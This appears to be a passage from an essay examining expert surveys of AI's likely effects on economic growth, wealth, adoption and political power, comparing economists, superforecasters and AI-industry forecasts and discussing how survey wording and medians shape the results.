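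A few people told Cunningham that their forecasts were moderate because AGI could either raise GDP or lower it. He replied that they should then have given much wider ranges that extended lower. The survey asked each person for the growth rate that they saw a one in ten chance of falling below. For the late 2040s, the economists' median answer was 0.4 per cent overall and 1.0 per cent in the rapid scenario, so rapid progress made them less worried about very low growth. A 5 per cent chance of collapse might not show up in that answer, but it would barely lower a person's median forecast either. Cunningham's reply therefore seems right.

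The respondents have a better defence in the survey's instructions. AI counted as having an ability if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. In the growth models, a boom requires copies that are much cheaper than people, and the scenario doesn't promise that. The instructions also reminded people that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 24 per cent of working hours in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2050. The superforecasters' figure for 2050 was 33 per cent. (These figures leave out work that no human does any more, so they understate AI's role.)

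The economists' forecasts imply that much of what AI could do in the rapid scenario would go unused for decades, or that something else would cancel the gains. In the earlier bottleneck example, making half of all tasks free doubled output even if the workers who lost those tasks stayed idle. Spread over 20 years, that doubling amounts to growth of 3.5 per cent a year from AI alone. The economists forecast 3.5 per cent in total, including the 2 per cent they expected with slow progress.

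In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists explained their growth forecasts by citing the slow spread of electricity, an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently.

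### Disagreement about AI or about economics

In 2025, Cunningham collected published forecasts of AI's effect on growth over the following decade and divided the forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". He thought the two groups disagreed about growth mainly because they disagreed about how capable AI would become.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84 per cent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 per cent from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

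This is good evidence that economists disagree with each other mostly about economics. It is weaker evidence about why they disagree with people who forecast growth of 30 per cent, since the survey may have reached few of them. The scenarios are also broad. If one person imagines AI that only just qualifies for the rapid scenario and another imagines AI far beyond that, the calculation counts their disagreement as economic even though it is about AI.

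The two sides may also continue to disagree because of the different starting beliefs that Asterisk Magazine pointed to. In an invented example, an economist gives a 1 per cent chance to growth above 10 per cent by 2045, and a technologist gives it 50 per cent. They then see evidence that is four times as likely if such a boom is coming as if it isn't. By the rules of probability, the economist should move to about 4 per cent and the technologist to 80. Both have responded reasonably to the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to about 76.

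Workplaces may help explain the starting beliefs. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), everyone interviewed from the leading AI companies said that people at work regularly discussed self-improving AI. Academics described a sceptical culture, shaped by decades of failed promises about AI and by a review process that rewards criticism. Company staff may know things that outsiders don't, but they also work with people who share their expectations.

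The newsletter post *AI's phony war?* argues that the divide mostly vanishes once both sides have to make forecasts. The near-term forecasts support this, since every group's overall median for growth between 2025 and 2029 was 2.4 or 2.5 per cent. But the groups differed more when they assumed rapid progress, with the AI experts' median growth forecast for the late 2040s almost two percentage points above the economists'.

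### Forecasts by people who sell AI

The highest forecasts come largely from people inside the industry. Amodei forecasts growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Aschenbrenner forecasts 30 per cent or more. Moll and Imas also cite Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They read this as growth of 100 per cent a year, though growth of only about 15 per cent a year would double an economy every five years. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

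Anthropic has also published economic scenarios, which the economist Diane Coyle describes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Growth is 2.4 per cent a year in the "modest" scenario, 5.4 per cent in the "substantial" one and 15.4 per cent in the "extreme" one. Amodei's range is therefore close to his own company's extreme scenario, while the substantial scenario is only slightly above Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 per cent. Coyle compares the extreme scenario to China's long boom, but China averaged only about 10 per cent a year even in its fastest decades, and it could copy technology that richer countries already had.

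Coyle's main criticism is that Anthropic, like most economists who study AI, works out how much more people could produce without asking what they would want the extra output for. Moll and Imas have a similar worry about demand.

Amodei and Douglas have a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells AI and needs investors to pay for its computing power. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that bets on AI. Erdil and Besiroglu, who estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, have since founded a company that aims to automate work. But people who expect a boom have good reason to join or start such companies, so their interests may result from their beliefs. Some of their predictions could also harm their companies. For example, Anthropic's extreme scenario includes unemployment of 12 per cent overall and 18 per cent among people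 who do cognitive work, which could encourage governments to regulate the company.

Academic economists have less money at stake, apart from Moll and his bet, but they may risk their reputations by predicting something that has never happened. Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds don't contradict Moll and Imas's claim, which covers only the next 10 to 15 years.

### Survey questions about power

Karger and colleagues asked about growth, productivity, jobs, incomes, inequality, life satisfaction and electricity use. Respondents mentioned war, unrest and the collapse of society only when explaining their GDP forecasts. Some of those who expected the fastest growth wrote that American GDP might stop being a relevant measure, or that the United States might no longer exist. The end of the United States would be an enormous political change, but the survey did not ask how likely respondents thought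 it was.

The forecasts closest to the question of power are those for income and wealth. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the labour share to fall from 55 per cent in 2025 to 45 per cent in 2050, and the AI experts expected 40 per cent. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of all wealth, a level last seen in the late 1930s, up from 71 per cent in 2023. Yet they expected median household income, after inflation, to rise from about $81,000 to $100,000.

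If they are right, most people will be richer but own a smaller share of the country's wealth. A general strike would still stop much of the economy, so workers would keep the leverage that Drago and Laine fear they will lose. Some respondents also thought rapid progress would make a universal basic income inevitable, which assumes governments would still have to listen to people who lost their jobs.

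In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 73 per cent said the possibility of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. These answers don't measure how likely the researchers thought this was, since a person can be extremely concerned about something they think has a 5 per cent chance of happening.

The same survey asked some respondents how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10 per cent. It asked others how likely AI advances were to cause the same outcome for any reason, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Losing control is only one possible reason, so the second figure ought to be at least as high as the first. Although different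 people answered the two versions, the result suggests that these estimates depend heavily on wording. Both versions also combine extinction with disempowerment, and it is unclear whether a human dictator who used AI to rule everyone else would count.

Growth is easier to ask experts about than power because governments publish GDP every quarter under agreed rules, so anyone can check the forecasts later. Power has no agreed yearly measure. Political scientists rate countries' democracy each year, but their ratings describe governments and could miss a company that decides who may use a powerful hacking tool. A survey can therefore give precise figures for growth and none for coups, and readers may conclude that experts expect little political change when the survey didn't ask about it.

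It would help if researchers asked more specific questions, such as how likely it is that, before 2040, an elected government in one of the 20 largest economies will cancel a national election, or that a large army will replace half of its soldiers with machines. People could check the answers to both, but neither question would cover a parliament that kept meeting while its decisions mattered less and less.

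### How fast AI would spread

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are a poor guide to when it will change society. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the field, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish what AI can do from how it is used and how that use changes society. Language models drafted most of the review, and human researchers directed and checked the work. The researchers found that many forecasters now expect AGI in the 2030s, and that much apparent disagreement comes from people answering questions about different stages.

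Sarma and colleagues' main example is less convincing. In Grace's survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. They say the second requires economic deployment as well as ability, which would imply that researchers expect AI to take decades to spread. But respondents were told to think about "feasibility, not adoption" in both cases. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence of how much wording affects answers than of researchers expecting AI to spread slowly.

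The forecasts of AI-assisted working hours are better evidence about how quickly AI will be adopted, and they suggest that economists and superforecasters expect adoption to be slow even if AI advances quickly. But they cover the whole economy, and police forces or armies could adopt AI much sooner.

### Interpreting the medians

A median forecast can fail to reflect the outcomes that would matter most. Suppose 75 of 100 experts expect growth of 3 per cent a year for 20 years and the other 25 expect 15 per cent. The median forecast is that the economy will become 1.8 times as large, but the mean is 5.4 times, because growth of 15 per cent a year would make the economy 16 times as large.

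Agreement is also weaker evidence when everyone relies on the same history. American growth has stayed near 2 per cent for so long that 69 economists may all start from that figure, which would make their forecasts far from independent. Superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on questions that were resolved within a few years. Nobody has a record of predicting what happens after machines learn to do most human work, and Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasters have no resolved forecasts to check themselves against.

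In early 2026, most of the economists and AI experts surveyed did not expect explosive growth, even with very capable AI. Their beliefs about AI itself may already have been changing. In a separate panel that the institute surveyed in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent in the main survey, although different people took part. Forecasts of growth within each scenario hardly differed between the two surveys.

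Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which possibilities to prepare for. Military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for an AI-assisted coup the same way. Even the economists who expected ordinary growth put the chance of rapid progress at about one in seven, which is high enough to justify preparing for both its political and its economic effects.
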